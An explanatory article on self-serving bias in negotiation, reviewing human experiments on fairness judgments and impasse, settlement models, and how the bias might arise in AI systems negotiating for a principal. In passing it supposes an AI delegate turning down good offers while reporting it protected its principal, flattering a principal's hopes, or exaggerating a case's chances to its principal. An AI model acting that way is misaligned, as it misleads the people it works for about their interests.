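# Self-serving bias in AI systems that negotiate for someone

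## Bargaining through a representative, and what self-serving bias means

In negotiation, self-serving bias is a tendency to judge whatever favours one's own side as fair or likely. The psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis measured it in 1979. They described two people who had worked at the same task, one for 7 hours and the other for 10, and asked how much the 10-hour worker should get if the 7-hour worker had received $25. The average answer was $35.24 when the respondent was the 10-hour worker and $30.29 when somebody else was. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, give the $4.95 difference as the measure of the bias.

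At the 7-hour worker's hourly rate, 10 hours come to $35.71, so people who had worked longer asked for almost exactly proportional pay. The other figure, $30.29, is about halfway between proportional pay and a flat $25 for each worker. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, report Messick and Sentis's own suggestion that people who put in less effort lean towards equal pay, while people who put in more lean towards proportional pay. If so, people chose whichever of two reasonable standards of fairness favoured them. The study was also a questionnaire about imaginary work, so no respondent earned more by giving a higher answer, which matters when the negotiator is a machine.

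### A simple sale

Suppose a woman wants to sell her bicycle and a shop has offered her $200 for it. She will take no less than that from a private buyer, so $200 is her reservation point, the worst terms a negotiator will accept before walking away. Rowe, in *More Terms in Negotiation*, ties the reservation point to the best alternative outside the negotiation, which here is the shop's offer. A buyer who can find a similar bicycle elsewhere for $230 has a reservation point of $230. The prices from $200 to $230 form the contract zone, the range of terms that both sides would accept. (The figures are those that Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, use to explain the same idea, which they call the bargaining zone.)

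An impasse is a negotiation that ends without a deal. In this sale, an impasse would lose the buyer and seller $30 of gain they could have shared. If the buyer's limit had been $190, there would be no contract zone, and walking away would be the right result. Impasses are common. Schweinsberg and colleagues cite an analysis of 25 million eBay negotiations, 55% of which ended in one. They also point out that a negotiator may want an impasse even when a contract zone exists, for instance to look tough to the next customer. A failed negotiation by itself is therefore weak evidence that anyone's judgment was wrong.

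The seller can also hand the bargaining over. She is then the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf someone else negotiates. A human who negotiates for her is a representative, and an AI system that does so is a delegate. Delegates already exist. In *Project Deal* (2026), the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade employees' belongings in an office marketplace. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) also lists commercial products, including a Pine AI service that negotiates users' bills by phone.

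A delegate's offers count without a human having to repeat them, unlike the suggestions of an AI system that advises a human negotiator or coaches one afterwards. A delegate also differs from a neutral go-between that learns both sides' interests, the role studied in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, notes that the offers and acceptances of such delegates directly determine the contract terms, and that systematic errors can then spread across many transactions. If a firm employs a hundred human buyers, some of their errors cancel out because their temperaments differ, but a firm that runs one model in a hundred negotiations may repeat the same error in all of them.

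### Tactics, bias and better information

Suppose the seller's delegate opens at $260 and then refuses to go below $240. The buyer cannot tell why. The delegate may estimate the fair price at $215 and be asking for more to leave room to come down. It may have come to rate $240 as fair because it is acting for the seller. Or the seller may have told it that she fitted new wheels last month, which the buyer doesn't know.

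Only the slanted estimate is an error of judgment. A tactical demand doesn't change the negotiator's private estimate, which is what it believes a neutral judge would award or call fair. Tactics can backfire. Schweinsberg and colleagues review experiments in which extreme first offers offended the other party and ended the talks. But a negotiator who makes that mistake has misjudged how the buyer would react, and may still know what the bicycle is worth. A neutral person who knew about the new wheels would raise the estimate too, so the remedy is to tell the buyer about them.

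A biased estimate has moved for a reason unrelated to the bicycle. Babcock and colleagues define a bias as a pattern of judgment that systematically departs from a normative rule. The rule here is that being on a side is not evidence for that side. Any one person can guess too high by accident, so experimenters assign people to sides at random, give everyone the same material (as Babcock and colleagues did with a mock lawsuit over a motorcycle accident), and compare averages. The prediction gap is the average private estimate on one side minus the average on the other, signed so that a positive gap means each side favours itself. Being made the plaintiff by a coin toss tells someone nothing about the accident, so if the plaintiffs' average is well above the defendants', at least one group is wrong, although the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

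Measuring a negotiator's private estimate takes some care. Thompson and Loewenstein had 42 business students bargain over wages as either the union or management, and gave both sides the same five-page case description. Before bargaining, each student wrote down a "fair wage from the vantage point of a neutral third party" on a sheet that the opponent would not see, and the students knew that their grades did not depend on the answer. The union side averaged $10.61 and management $10.46. In the case they were given, that 15-cent difference was worth $600,000 to the union.

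An older experiment by Van Avermaet, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, lacked this precaution. Participants filled in a questionnaire and then divided $7 with another person. They kept $4.68 on average when they had done more of the work, and $3.33 when they had done less. Nobody had told them to take a *fair* share, so these amounts could reflect the same bias, or participants could have known exactly what was fair and wanted more.

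*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI delegates, takes its standards from agency law. A delegate must not bind the principal to terms worse than the principal's limit, exceed its authority, give away the principal's secrets, or make false factual claims on the principal's behalf. It must also keep pursuing a remedy when the other side stonewalls. A delegate can be loyal in this sense without thinking that the principal is right. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, draws a similar line in saying that Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests.

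So the seller's delegate can open at $260, keep quiet about the shop's $200, and still tell the seller in private that $215 would be a good price, but it must not invent a rival bidder. The seller is worse off with a delegate that has convinced itself she should get $240, because it will turn down $225 and report that it protected her interests.

Information and bias are harder to separate in practice than in an experiment, because principals rarely tell their delegates everything relevant. The seller mentions the new wheels and forgets the cracked mudguard. A high estimate may be reasonable given her account, but it becomes an error if the delegate doesn't allow for sellers' tendency to describe only the good points.

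### How a language model comes to act for someone

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. A developer turns one into a delegate by writing a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the other side normally does not see. The principal supplies the brief, which contains the instructions and information for this particular negotiation, such as what is for sale, the lowest acceptable price, any relevant papers, and perhaps a preferred tone. The software often adds the brief to the system prompt.

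During bargaining, each time the other side sends a message, the software typically gives the model its instructions, the brief, and both sides' offers and arguments so far, and the model writes the next reply. Its earlier arguments are therefore part of the input for its later ones. The principal may stay in contact through a separate channel. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* describes clarifications and results passing between principal and delegate while the delegate talks to the counterparty. The counterparty's messages do not have the same standing as the principal's. Under Anthropic's rules, an AI system negotiating for the other side is not one of Claude's principals, and Claude need not follow its instructions.

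Training also gives the model habits. Developers first train it on a huge amount of human writing, then adjust it, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer.

The delegate earns no commission and will never ride the bicycle, but its estimate may still be slanted. Messick and Sentis's respondents had no money riding on their answers either. The same slant is called role-induced bias when it occurs in someone who was merely assigned to a side and may have no personal stake in it. Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that a slant could arise because people distort facts as they take them in, recall the favourable ones more easily, or give them more weight. A delegate might do something comparable when most of the text it is working from is the seller's facts and its own arguments for the seller.

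Training is another possible source. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, argue that human biases probably enter models through human-written data and human feedback. They tested 20 models for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Those models are now well out of date, and the tests cast them as managers making decisions, not as parties to a dispute, so the result supports only the general suspicion that models pick up human biases. Feedback from raters may also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A principal who hopes for $240 will usually let that hope show in the brief, and a sycophantic model may go along with it. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid sycophancy, but the instruction doesn't show whether training achieves that aim.

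A model might also be less biased than a human representative, since it has no reputation in the office to protect and can write the buyer's case as fluently as the seller's. This needs to be tested, and in one respect testing is easier with models than with people, because a researcher can give two copies of the same model the same file and change only the sentence that names its side.

A model's private estimate is harder to define. One can take it to be the figure the model gives when asked, away from the other side, what a neutral judge would decide. This definition leaves open whether a language model believes anything. Experimenters can pay people for accurate guesses, but they can only instruct a model to be accurate, and it might still argue for its side when it answers. A researcher could then mistake advocacy for a distorted estimate, though either would do the same damage to a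 principal who relies on the figure.

### Two other meanings of the term

Psychologists also use "self-serving bias" to mean taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The two senses are related, because people who overrate their contribution will probably overrate the reward they deserve for it. Thompson and Loewenstein mention that married couples' estimates of their own shares of the housework generally add up to more than 100%. But measuring one bias does not measure the other. Malberg and colleagues include "self-serving bias" among their 30 biases, and the psychological literature they cite for it is mostly about credit and blame.

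More recent evidence also suggests keeping them separate. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), pairs of AI agents made risky choices in a game and then divided the credit for a good outcome or the blame for a bad one. The agents showed a weaker form of the human egocentric bias. After the researchers controlled for the distance between the partners, an agent's bias had almost no correlation with its willingness to compromise (−0.04). How a delegate assigns blame may therefore reveal little about how it will bargain.

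The term "self-serving bias" could also describe another phenomenon known to AI researchers, in which a model that grades several pieces of text may score its own higher than they deserve. This bias favours the model itself and can occur without a principal or a dispute.

### From an assigned side to a lost deal

Suppose the delegate in the bicycle sale learns that it acts for the seller, and self-serving bias raises its private estimate of a fair price from $215 to $240. It then refuses anything under $235, which becomes its reservation point in practice, whatever the shop has offered. The buyer's limit is still $230, so there is no longer a contract zone and the talks end in an impasse, although any price between $200 and $230 would have left both people better off.

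Schweinsberg and colleagues describe this sequence in human negotiators, and add that a fair proposal from the other side then looks aggressive. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) review the experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* and conclude that the bias causes impasse rather than merely accompanying it.

For a delegate, the least certain step is the one from private estimate to reservation point. Thompson and Loewenstein explain this step in people by a dislike of unfair terms, which can be strong enough that a negotiator rejects a profitable settlement to avoid doing worse than the other party. A language model may not share that dislike. In a lawsuit, its estimate would affect its reservation point even without the dislike, because a judge decides if the talks fail, and the value of walking away then depends largely on the estimated award. In an ordinary sale, the principal can write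 the limit into the brief, and a delegate instructed to accept $200 has less room to act on its own idea of fairness. It can still hold out for $235 until the buyer goes elsewhere, or advise the seller to raise her limit.

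## How biased estimates shrink the range of possible deals

In a lawsuit, each side's reservation point can be calculated from its private estimate of the award and its legal fees. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning $100,000, so the expected award, meaning the average over many such trials, is $50,000. A trial also costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. A plaintiff who knows the odds expects to keep $45,000 after a trial and should accept any settlement above that. A defendant who knows the odds expects to lose $55,000 and should pay any amount below that. The contract zone therefore runs from $45,000 to $55,000, and its width is the $10,000 in legal fees that the two sides save by settling.

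Real litigants have to guess the odds. In the early 1970s William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould worked out what follows from this, and Danzon and Lillard, in *Settlement Out of Court*, credit the resulting model to them and others. The plaintiff will accept no less than its own estimate of the award minus its costs. The defendant will pay no more than its own estimate plus its costs. A deal is possible only if the plaintiff's minimum is no higher than the defendant's maximum, which rearranges to:

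plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate ≤ plaintiff's costs + defendant's costs

The left-hand side is the prediction gap for a single case. In the example, the two sides can settle if the gap is at most 10.

The condition assumes that both sides care only about the average amount of money. Landes (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of the Courts*, adds that litigants who enjoy risk are more likely to go to trial. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a deal. Posner (1973), in *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, accepted that two sides might fail to agree on a price even when a range of prices would suit both, but assumed that this was rare. Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, reads most of the laboratory evidence as showing that narrower contract zones lead to more disputes, although some theorists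 have argued that wider zones do, because they leave more to fight over. If Dickinson is right, a bias can prevent deals even when it narrows the zone without closing it.

### One slanted estimate, then two

Suppose the plaintiff's estimate rises to 56 while the defendant's stays at 50. The plaintiff's minimum rises to 51, and the contract zone shrinks to between 51 and 55. If the two sides have equal bargaining power and settle at the midpoint, the price rises from 50 to 53, so the plaintiff gains 3 from its error.

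The plaintiff's gain grows with its error until its estimate reaches 60, where its minimum is 55 and it takes the whole saving from settling. At 61, its minimum is 56, which is more than the defendant will pay, so the case goes to trial and the plaintiff nets 45 on average, 10 less than it would have received with an estimate of 60.

If each side's estimate is off by 6 in its own favor, the plaintiff expects an award of 56 and the defendant expects 44. The plaintiff then wants at least 51, and the defendant will pay at most 49. Either error alone would have left room for a deal, but together they put the estimates 12 apart, and the case goes to trial. The plaintiff nets 45 and the defendant pays 55, so each is 5 worse off than if they had settled at 50.

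They may not find out that they made a mistake. In a single trial the plaintiff either gains 95 or loses 5, and neither result shows whether the chance of winning was 50% or 56%. Finding the error would require comparing estimates with verdicts over many cases.

The harm also depends on the stakes. Posner wrote the condition in terms of each side's estimated chance of winning, and called it "mutual optimism" when both sides think their chances are good. Here each side puts its own chance at 56%. If the claim were worth 80 instead of 100, the gap would be 9.6 and the case could still settle. At 200 the gap would be 24. *Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz, 2010), a review of this literature, gives the general rule that a deal becomes impossible when the difference between the two sides' probabilities of the plaintiff winning exceeds the joint costs divided by the size of the judgment.

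Bias therefore does more damage when trials are cheaper. Posner pointed out that reducing the cost of litigation might raise total spending on disputes, because more people would litigate. The same could happen if AI systems do much of the trial preparation. If each side's costs fell from 5 to 2, the contract zone would shrink to 48–52, and a slant of slightly more than 2 on each side would close it.

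### Why a principal might want a slanted delegate

Suppose each principal can choose between a neutral delegate, which estimates the award at 50, and a biased one, whose estimate is 6 more favorable to that principal. The results follow from the arithmetic above.

| | Defendant's delegate is neutral (50) | Defendant's delegate is slanted (44) |
|---|---|---|
| **Plaintiff's delegate is neutral (50)** | Settle at 50 | Settle at 47 |
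| **Plaintiff's delegate is slanted (56)** | Settle at 53 | Trial: plaintiff nets 45, defendant pays 55 |

The plaintiff does better with a slanted delegate against a neutral opponent (53 instead of 50), but with a neutral delegate against a slanted opponent (47 instead of 45). The defendant faces the same choice in reverse. Game theorists call this pattern a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

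A slanted delegate therefore gains 3 against a neutral opponent and loses 2 against a slanted one, so it benefits its principal on average as long as fewer than 60% of opponents are slanted. If 60% of delegates on each side were slanted, 36% of cases would go to trial and the average plaintiff would end up with 48.2. Both sides would be worse off than if slanted delegates did not exist, even though each principal would be choosing sensibly.

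That calculation assumes that the two delegates' biases are independent. If both principals use the same model, and it is biased towards whichever side it represents, every case falls in the bottom right-hand cell.

Before this literature existed, the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, for instance by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change. Fershtman and Judd applied similar reasoning to business in 1987, arguing that a firm's owners can gain at a rival's expense by paying their manager partly for sales, because the rival then has to adapt to a more aggressive competitor.

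*The Success and Survival of Cautious Optimism* (Bar-Gill, 2002) uses the same logic to explain why optimism persists among litigants and lawyers. In its model, people with different degrees of optimism meet at random as plaintiffs and defendants, and the degrees that earn more become more common. Pessimists die out because they accept bad settlements, and extreme optimists die out because they always end up in court. If everyone has the same degree of optimism, the stable result is that each side slants its estimate by half the joint costs of trial. In the running example, the estimates are then 55 and 45, and both reservation points are 50. The two sides settle at the same price as two neutral parties would, but a small further disagreement would send them to trial.

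Bar-Gill then added random error to the defendant's estimate of the odds. With 500 at stake, joint costs of 100 and an error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the stable bias fell from 10 percentage points to 7.1, and 86% of cases settled. Unbiased litigants would have settled all of them, because errors of that size are too small to eliminate their wider contract zone.

In *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, Heifetz and Segev (2004) reach a similar conclusion for a class of bargaining procedures, finding that the population ends up moderately tough. These models suggest why a bias could survive, but they don't show that any actual bias arose this way. A language model's slant could just as well be a by-product of training that market competition has not yet tested.

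The advantage also depends on what the other side knows. Heifetz and Segev assume that the opponent can observe the bargainer's toughness and adjust to it. If a neutral defendant makes a final offer of 50 without knowing that the plaintiff's delegate will refuse anything under 51, the slant causes a trial without improving the offer. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) makes the same point with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Evolution eliminates tough responders unless the proposer can see their commitment to reject low offers. An AI delegate's toughness may be easier to observe than a person's, because a counterparty that knows which model it faces could practise against a copy.

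Even when toughness gets a better deal, it does not require a false estimate. The plaintiff could get the same 53 with a neutral delegate by forbidding it to accept less than 51, if the defendant believes the instruction. The plaintiff would still know that the case is worth 50, and could withdraw the instruction after learning that the defendant had set a similar limit. But an instruction that the plaintiff can withdraw is less convincing than a delegate whose actual estimate is 56.

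A slanted estimate also tends to affect decisions outside the bargaining. Bar-Gill notes that if the client has the final say on settlement, a lawyer may get better terms by exaggerating the client's chances to the client, although this breaches legal ethics rules. A delegate that did the same would mislead its principal about whether to sue, how much to spend on the case and how much money to set aside.

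### Refusing a profitable deal because it seems unfair

So far the estimate has mattered only as a forecast of what the judge will do. But people also dislike unfair terms, as Thompson and Loewenstein described, and this dislike can cause an impasse even when the settlement condition allows a deal.

Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award 54, the defendant expects 46, and each side would pay 5 in fees at trial. The plaintiff then expects to end up with 49 and the defendant expects to lose 51, so both could accept a settlement of 50. But suppose each side also regards its own estimate as the fair amount, and minds each unit of unfairness as much as losing an extra half unit of money. A settlement of 50 is 4 less than the plaintiff considers fair, so it feels like 48. A trial is still worth 49 to the plaintiff, who expects the judge to award the fair amount, so the plaintiff refuses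 to settle. The defendant also refuses, because paying 50 feels like paying 52, which is worse than the expected loss of 51 at trial. In this example, the dislike of unfairness lowers the largest gap between estimates that still allows a deal from 10 to about 6.7.

In the bicycle sale, a biased estimate may lead to an impasse only in this way, because the shop will pay $200 regardless of what the seller's delegate thinks is fair.

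This route applies to a language model only if the model refuses offers that beat the principal's alternative, even when refusing can't bring a better one, and refuses more often as its private estimate of the fair price rises. A researcher could test this by making the seller's delegate a final offer of $225 for the bicycle, with the shop's $200 as the only alternative, and varying facts that affect the fair price but not the shop's offer. A model that always accepts either doesn't dislike unfair offers or doesn't act on that dislike.

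A refusal would be harder to interpret. The model might have mistakenly treated the final offer as negotiable, or it might be repeating a pattern from human writing in which people turn down insulting offers. The seller may also have told it not to let anyone take advantage of her. In that case, refusing $225 could serve her wishes, because she would rather lose $25 than feel cheated. But the model's judgment of what counts as cheating could still be biased.

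### Other reasons why deals fail

Negotiations can also fail when neither side has a biased estimate. Of the other causes, economists have studied private information most closely. *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* (Landeo, 2014) reviews the main models, including one by Lucian Bebchuk in which the defendant knows how strong the case is and the plaintiff does not.

Suppose, in a variation on the running example, that the defendant has seen a document that fixes the award at either 30 or 70, while the plaintiff knows only that the two are equally likely. The plaintiff makes one final demand. If it asks for 35, every defendant pays. If it asks for 75, defendants who face an award of 70 pay and the others go to trial, where the plaintiff nets 25. Asking for 75 brings in 50 on average, so the plaintiff does that, and half the cases end in an impasse. This happens even though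 neither side has misjudged anything and the average estimate on both sides is 50.

If both sides have the same file and still reach an impasse, private information about the case cannot explain it. McAdams (1998), in a review of experiments in law and economics, quotes Alvin Roth's conclusion that disagreements remain common in laboratories even without the most obvious sources of private information. Most of that evidence comes from anonymous bargaining, though, and people who bargain face to face reach efficient deals more often. The finding is evidence against private information as a complete explanation, but it does not show that bias causes the disagreements.

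Outside the laboratory, private information should leave a pattern in the cases that reach court. *Settlement* (2012), a survey of the theory, describes bargaining as a screen in which less severe cases tend to settle and more severe ones may go to trial. In the document example, the sorting is reversed because the defendant is the better-informed side. A bias of the same size in every case would not sort cases by strength.

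*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) cites an experiment on final-offer arbitration, in which an arbitrator must choose one side's offer. On average, participants put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their own offer at 68%. The true average has to be 50%, and private information cannot explain the difference. But Yildiz's review also cites Farber and Bazerman's argument that optimism cannot explain why settlement rates are higher under final-offer arbitration than under ordinary arbitration, in which the arbitrator can choose any outcome.

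A third explanation is honest error. George Priest and Benjamin Klein assumed in 1984 that each litigant's estimate is right on average but off by a random amount in any one case. Suppose each side's estimate of the 50 award is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low. In a quarter of cases the plaintiff guesses 56 and the defendant 44, and those cases go to trial. In another quarter the plaintiff guesses 44 and the defendant 56, which makes settlement especially easy. The prediction gap averages zero across all cases.

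A researcher who looked only at failed negotiations would find a gap of 12 in every one and might conclude that litigants are biased. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to collect estimates before bargaining starts and average them over all cases, including those that settle. With language models, they can also run the same file many times on each side, since a model's answers vary from run to run. A delegate can reduce random errors by averaging several of its own estimates, but this doesn't remove a slant that all the estimates share.

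In *Bargaining Without a Common Prior*, Yildiz raised a different objection to the link between optimism and impasse. The paper studies two people dividing a dollar that loses value with each round of delay. Making the next offer is an advantage, and each person is overconfident about getting to make it. Suppose the dollar falls to 60 cents after one round and to nothing after that, and each is certain of making the last offer. Each expects to get the full 60 cents by waiting. They cannot both get 60 cents from the dollar now, so they don't agree.

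A longer negotiation can make an immediate deal possible, even if both people remain just as overconfident throughout. Suppose there are four rounds, and the dollar loses 40% of its value after each one. Each person knows that the other will also be stubborn later, so whoever makes the offer in the second round will have to give the other person 36% of what is left to get a deal. That leaves 64% of 60 cents, or about 38 cents, as the most that either expects from waiting. They can both have more than that immediately, so they agree in the first round. Yildiz proved that, in general, two sides settle at once if both will remain optimistic for long enough and both know it.

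The theorem concerns optimism about shares in a future agreement. Yildiz points out that it doesn't cover optimism about an outside option that a party expects to take. A trial is one such option, and when Vasserman and Yildiz modelled litigants who are optimistic about the judge's decision, strong optimism did lead to impasse. Moderate optimism led litigants to wait in the hope that new evidence would prove them right, and in some cases to settle just before the trial.

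A researcher could separate optimism about the verdict from optimism about bargaining strength by replacing the uncertain verdict with a fixed payment that both delegates know they will receive if the talks fail. Deals that had failed because of a biased forecast of the award should then go through. If the delegates still hold out until shortly before a deadline, they may be overestimating their bargaining strength, or one may be refusing terms it judges unfair.

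These causes can also combine. *Legal Interpretative Process and Litigants' Cognitive Biases* (Deffains and Langlais, 2009) added self-serving bias and risk aversion to Bebchuk's private-information model, and found that risk aversion could either raise or lower the number of trials. Dickinson's work shows why this complicates measurement. Suppose a gamble pays 100 or 200 with equal chances. A risk-neutral person would accept 150 in place of it, while a moderately cautious person might accept 146. If the cautious person also overestimates the chance of the higher payment, at 54%, the acceptable amount returns to 150. This is the same reservation point an unbiased, risk-neutral person would have, so it doesn't reveal the bias.

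Dickinson therefore measured both caution and beliefs in a bargaining experiment. The average participant was cautious and optimistic. Optimists were significantly more likely to end up in a dispute, while attitudes to risk had no statistically significant effect on the dispute rate. A test of AI delegates would likewise have to ask for the private estimate and the lowest acceptable offer separately, since the offer could look ordinary even if the estimate were biased.

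## How people come to think their own side's terms are fair

George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff, Colin Camerer and Linda Babcock wanted to know why some lawsuits go to trial, when about 95% of civil disputes settle and a trial leaves the two sides with less money in total. For *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), they set up a mock lawsuit so that they could record each side's private estimates before bargaining began.

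In the lawsuit, a motorcyclist sues the driver of a car for $100,000 after a collision. The researchers adapted the case from a real one in Texas and reused it in several later experiments. They randomly assigned participants to be the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same 27 pages of testimony and witness reports. Participants knew that the other side had the same pages, and that a judge had read them and already decided on an award, but they did not know the amount, which was $30,560.

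Before bargaining, each participant wrote down a guess at the judge's award and a figure for a fair settlement. The researchers could pay for accurate guesses, but not for accurate fairness figures, because only the guess has a right answer. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that in the 1995 version of the experiment, every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 to the participants, and a guess within $5,000 of the award earned a $1 bonus. The bonus was therefore worth as much as an extra $10,000 in the settlement.

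The pair then had six five-minute rounds to settle. In each round, both sides submitted sealed offers at the same time. If the offers overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. A plaintiff who settled for $40,000 in the third round kept $30,000 after fees. A pair that never settled got the judge's decision, after paying $25,000 each in fees.

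In the 1993 experiment, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants', and their figures for a fair settlement were about $17,700 higher. The size of the gap between a pair's guesses strongly predicted whether they would fail to settle.

A later run of the same case gives an idea of how strong. When Babcock and colleagues used it with 49 pairs of business students, the prediction gap averaged $6,562 in the 39 pairs that settled and $41,800 in the 10 that did not. (About half of the pairs had first listed the weaknesses in their own case, which reduced the bias, so the contrast comes partly from that.)

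Even a gap of $41,800 is less than the $50,000 in fees that a pair saves by settling immediately, so by the settlement condition these pairs could have made a deal in the first round. But each failed round reduces the saving by $10,000, so after one failure a pair with that gap has no contract zone left. If either side opened with an ambitious demand, intending to come down later, it used up the only round in which a deal was possible. With a more typical gap of $20,000, the pair has until the fourth round. The bias and an ordinary bargaining tactic can therefore together cause an impasse that neither would have caused alone.

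The 1993 researchers concluded that participants seemed to care more about getting a settlement they considered fair than about maximizing their expected payoff, so some pairs may have had even less room to agree.

### Learning the side before or after reading

The 1993 result is a correlation. A combative person might write down an extreme estimate and also refuse reasonable offers, without the estimate causing the refusal. To rule this out, the same four researchers varied when people learned their sides in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Some pairs learned their sides before they read the case. The others read it, wrote down both figures, and only then learned their sides. All the pairs bargained under the same rules.

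Of the pairs who knew their sides while reading, 28% reached an impasse, compared with 6% of those who found out afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed by about $18,600 in the first group and $6,900 in the second.

Combative people were equally likely to land in either group, so temperament poorly explains the difference in impasses. Something about knowing one's side earlier caused the difference.

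The participants in the second group did not yet have a side when they wrote their guesses, so the future plaintiffs had no reason to guess higher than the future defendants. The $6,900 gap between them was therefore luck, not a smaller bias. For the same reason, comparing the two gaps cannot show when the bias arises.

The impasse rates are more informative on that point. After the second group learned their sides, they had up to half an hour of bargaining, with money at stake, to convince themselves they were right, yet nearly all of them settled. So the harm came from having a side while reading the case and forming a first estimate, and having one during the bargaining did little harm by itself. According to Autor, the design was based on the hypothesis that people find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

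The second group read the case neutrally and also wrote down a neutral figure. Either could explain the result, since people may stick to a number they have written down. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a third group that reads the case without a side, learns its side, and then writes its estimates.

Some evidence also suggests that the timing mattered because it changed people's estimates, rather than, for example, making them feel more attached to their side. Autor points out that the timing no longer seemed to matter after controlling for differences in the two sides' perceptions. This evidence is weaker than the impasse rates because the researchers could randomize when people learned their sides but not what they then believed.

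Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that the finding is limited as a remedy, because people in a real accident know from the start who hit whom. An AI delegate could in principle read the file before learning whom it represents, but its system prompt usually names the principal first, which puts it in the position of the participants who more often failed to settle.

### A smaller effect in 2019

*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Again, fewer pairs settled when they knew their sides before reading, but the effect was substantially smaller than in the original. A Bayesian analysis, which measures how far new data should shift belief between competing models, moved most of the credibility to the model with no effect.

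Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success, and attribute the Bayesian result to the smaller effect in a highly controlled setting. This is reasonable, because an analysis that compares "no effect" with "an effect as large as the first one" can favour "no effect" even when a small effect is real. But the same data would also be unsurprising if there were no effect and the small difference were due to chance. The replication therefore modestly supports the direction of the 1995 result and counts against its size.

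The smaller figure is the safer one to use when planning a similar test with AI delegates. Detecting an effect half as large takes roughly four times as many negotiations, which is affordable with language models.

### Strikes over a few cents

In Thompson and Loewenstein's wage experiment there was no judge to predict. The union side put the fair wage 15 cents higher than management did, and the 21 pairs then exchanged written offers without speaking. Each exchange counted as a day. If they had no deal after two days, a strike began, and its cost to each side grew faster the longer it lasted:

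union's cost = $50,000 × days + $5,000 × days²

management's cost = $100,000 × days + $15,000 × days²

The average strike lasted 7.4 days. A 7-day strike cost the union $595,000, almost exactly what the 15 cents was worth to it. It cost management $1,435,000, nearly twice the $750,000 that the 15 cents was worth to management.

Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes. The line that best fitted the data was:

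strike days = 5.4 + 13.6 × (union's fair wage − management's fair wage, in dollars)

At the average difference of 15 cents, the second term comes to about 2 days. The equation predicts the other 5.4 days even for two people who agree exactly on what is fair. Differences over fairness accounted for 24% of the variation in strike length, so most of the lost money in this experiment probably had other causes, such as each side waiting for the other to move first.

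In a second experiment, 90 pairs bargained over a teacher's salary between $24,000 and $26,000, with one person representing the teachers' union and the other the school board. Half of the pairs said what salary they thought was fair before bargaining, and the union side's figure was $355 higher on average. The other half were asked afterwards, and the difference was only $170. Thompson and Loewenstein also found that disagreement about fairness had a correlation of 0.50 with the length of the strike when they measured it before bargaining, but only 0.07 when they measured it afterwards. A researcher who asked an AI delegate for its private estimate of fair terms only at the end of a negotiation could easily miss the bias that had prolonged it.

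Some of the pairs also received a page of background about the previous year, with some events favouring the teachers and some favouring the board. A separate group of 28 people had judged the page neutral overall. Among pairs who read it, 22% settled on the even split of $25,000, compared with 43% of those who did not. People on the teachers' side who read the page also thought a higher salary was fair than those who did not ($25,273 compared with $25,122).

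Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that extra facts give each side more material to interpret in its own favour. Their evidence is mixed, because the page of extra facts did not significantly change what the board's side thought was fair and did not directly affect the length of strikes. Still, it is a reason not to assume that two negotiators will come closer together if both receive more information.

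### Forgetting the other side's arguments, or discounting them

The slant could come from any of the three sources that Thompson and Loewenstein proposed: misreading, selective recall or uneven weighting.

The best-known example of misreading comes from a football game between Princeton and Dartmouth, which Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril studied in 1954. Students from both universities watched the same film of the game and counted fouls. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many by Dartmouth as by their own team, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number for each. These students, though, had been loyal to their teams since long before they saw the film. Thompson and Loewenstein thought misreading was unlikely to explain the results of their own wage experiment, because the facts in the case were stated unambiguously.

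The teachers' salary experiment also tested the other two explanations. After the bargaining, the researchers unexpectedly asked participants who had read the background page to list the facts they remembered for each side and rate each fact's importance. On average, people recalled 4.18 facts that supported their own side and 3.52 that supported the other. Board negotiators whose recall was more lopsided also thought a lower salary was fair. The equivalent result for the teachers' side was weaker and could have been chance. The importance ratings showed no bias. This suggests that people forgot more of the facts supporting the other side but gave full weight to the ones they remembered.

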